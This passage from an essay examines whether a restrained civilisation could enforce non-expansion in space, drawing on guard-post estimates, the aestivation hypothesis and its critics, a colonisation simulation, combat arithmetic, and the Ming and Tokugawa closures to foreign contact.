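An enforcer might be able to cover the Galaxy with guard posts that have no settlers and still claim to be restrained. The posts would need to be close enough to stop a newcomer before it spread. Suppose a young civilisation takes 1,000 years to get from its first radio signals to its first interstellar launch. A post could detect the signals and get a ship there before the launch if it was within about 330 light years and its ships flew at half the speed of light, or within 90 light years if they flew at a tenth. If the Galaxy is a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, covering it would take roughly 75,000 posts in the first case and nearly 4 million in the second. Even 4 million posts would be very few compared with the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars.

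Such posts could be small, because a newcomer would be weak, but they would be of little use against a mature civilisation arriving from another galaxy. They would also be hard to reconcile with non-expansion, since each post would control who else could use its star. Outsiders who had never agreed to any limit could fairly call this an empire, even if its territory were left unsettled.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe a civilisation that would behave in much the same way out of self-interest. Erasing one bit of information takes energy of at least

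kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. The universe is cooling, so the same energy will pay for more computation later. By their estimate, a civilisation that waited about 1.4 trillion years could do up to 10^30 times as much. It would therefore expand early to secure raw materials, then go dormant until the universe was cold. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and offer it as a reason why nobody has seen aliens.

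A sleeping civilisation could lose its stored resources to latecomers, so Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave automated guards behind. The guards would stop invaders, younger civilisations and the sleeping civilisation's own impatient members from wasting those resources, and might ban large-scale colonisation by self-copying probes. Younger civilisations inside the territory would then live under non-expansion enforced by a singleton. But the singleton would have expanded first, and would be saving the stars for its own later use.

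On the same estimate, a civilisation willing to wait might not need to expand at all. If waiting multiplies the available computation by 10^30, the mass of the Earth alone could eventually support more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. A civilisation with limited ambitions could satisfy them at home. Sandberg and colleagues think such civilisations may be common, but warn in a footnote that staying at home is risky because expansive ones may be around.

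The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, writing with Hanson, rejected the estimate in 2019. They argued that the universe already contains vast reservoirs able to absorb the disorder that computers produce, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the background to cool. If they are right, a power could not make up for a lack of territory by waiting. *Hidden universal expansion*, a blog post announcing the aestivation paper, raises another difficulty. Even a sleeping civilisation should have machines that collect gas and keep stars from drifting out of galaxies, and it is not obvious why it would hide them.

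The paper's account of conflict is useful even if no civilisation aestivates. When two large, mature civilisations meet, each can call on forces from about the same distance, so they should be evenly matched. They might fight, keep a border or merge. Either could also deter an invasion by threatening to destroy whatever the invader wanted. A civilisation confined to one star would have far fewer forces and much less that it could threaten to destroy.

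A small territory would also fall sooner. In one simple model, Sandberg and colleagues assume the attacker's forces grow with the square of time, as word of the war spreads through its territory. The time the defender can hold out then grows with the two-thirds power of its territory's radius, so a territory eight times as wide lasts four times as long. The threat from other groups of galaxies should end in roughly 100 billion years, once they have drifted out of reach.

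An enforcer that did spread might have trouble holding its territory. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, simulated a galaxy of 200 habitable planets. Each occupied planet has a population, an environment and a level of technology, and sends colonists to its nearest neighbour once it is advanced enough. They mainly varied how many expeditions each planet could send before it stopped.

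A civilisation limited to two, three or four expeditions per planet grew and then shrank to a stable size, because colonies on poor planets died out and nobody replaced them. It needed at least three expeditions per planet to fill the galaxy even briefly, and an unlimited number to keep all of it. When two civilisations began at about the same time, each took roughly half the galaxy. If one began slightly earlier, it either wiped out the other or left it with a few planets.

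Guard posts might fail in the same way, and an enforcer that stopped replacing them would leave gaps in which a rival could grow. But the result follows fairly directly from how the students set up the model, in which colonies often die and a planet that has used up its expeditions can't try again. The model came from a summer research project and included one flat galaxy and at most two civilisations. Well-built machines might last much longer than the simulated colonies.

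The battles in the model show how badly a small power could do without a defensive advantage. The winner is the side with the larger value of

fighting effectiveness × (number of fighters)².

In the paper's example, 2,000 fighters with an effectiveness of 0.3 beat 3,000 with an effectiveness of 0.1. The rule multiplies each side's effectiveness by the square of its numbers, which gives 1.2 million for the smaller force and 0.9 million for the larger. A power outnumbered ten to one would need to be 100 times as effective to match its opponent. The rule leaves out prepared defences, which might help a home system a great deal.

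### Ming China and Tokugawa Japan

Two Asian governments restrained overseas expansion for long periods, and outsiders eventually forced both countries open. China's Ming dynasty banned private sea trade in 1371. The state sent seven great fleets across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, some as far as East Africa, and then stopped. China had no other ruler who could take over the project, but in divided Europe, Christopher Columbus won support in Spain after failing to get it in Portugal.

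The Ming government was much better at stopping official fleets than private ships. Smugglers and pirates flourished along the Chinese coast, and in 1567 the government legalised much of the private trade it had banned. The ban therefore weakened from within long before foreigners could have ended it by force. The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, introduced restrictions of its own and from 1757 confined Western traders to one port. Britain ended that system in the First Opium War, and the 1842 treaty opened five ports.

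Japan's closure was stricter. Japanese merchants had settled in ports across Southeast Asia by the early 1600s, but in 1635 the Tokugawa government made it punishable by death for its subjects to go abroad or to return from abroad. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and limited European trade to a Dutch post at Nagasaki. The travel ban held for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships, and Japan signed a treaty the following year. The Tokugawa government lifted the ban in 1866 and fell soon afterwards.

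The Japanese government had warning from Dutch and Chinese reports of China's defeat. In 1842 it softened its orders to fire on foreign ships but kept the country closed. This fits Hanson's prediction that a government may give little weight to a distant threat, although this one was only about a decade away.

The Ming and Tokugawa cases are good evidence that one government can keep its own people at home for a couple of centuries, but much weaker evidence about space, partly because neither government refrained from expansion. The Ming occupied northern Vietnam for twenty years, and a Japanese domain conquered the Ryukyu Islands in 1609 with Tokugawa approval. Both governments wanted to control trade and foreign influence, and did not object to gaining territory. They also knew that powerful foreigners existed, whereas a restrained civilisation might never meet any.

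Expanding outsiders would also have a different kind of advantage from Perry's, which came largely from industrial technology that Japan could buy and copy. Within about fifty years of opening, Japan had defeated both China and Russia and was building an overseas empire. Two civilisations that had each spent millions of years on science might have nearly the same technology, so the one that stayed at home would be short of stars rather than knowledge. It could not make up that shortage by learning from the outsiders if they had already taken every galaxy within reach.
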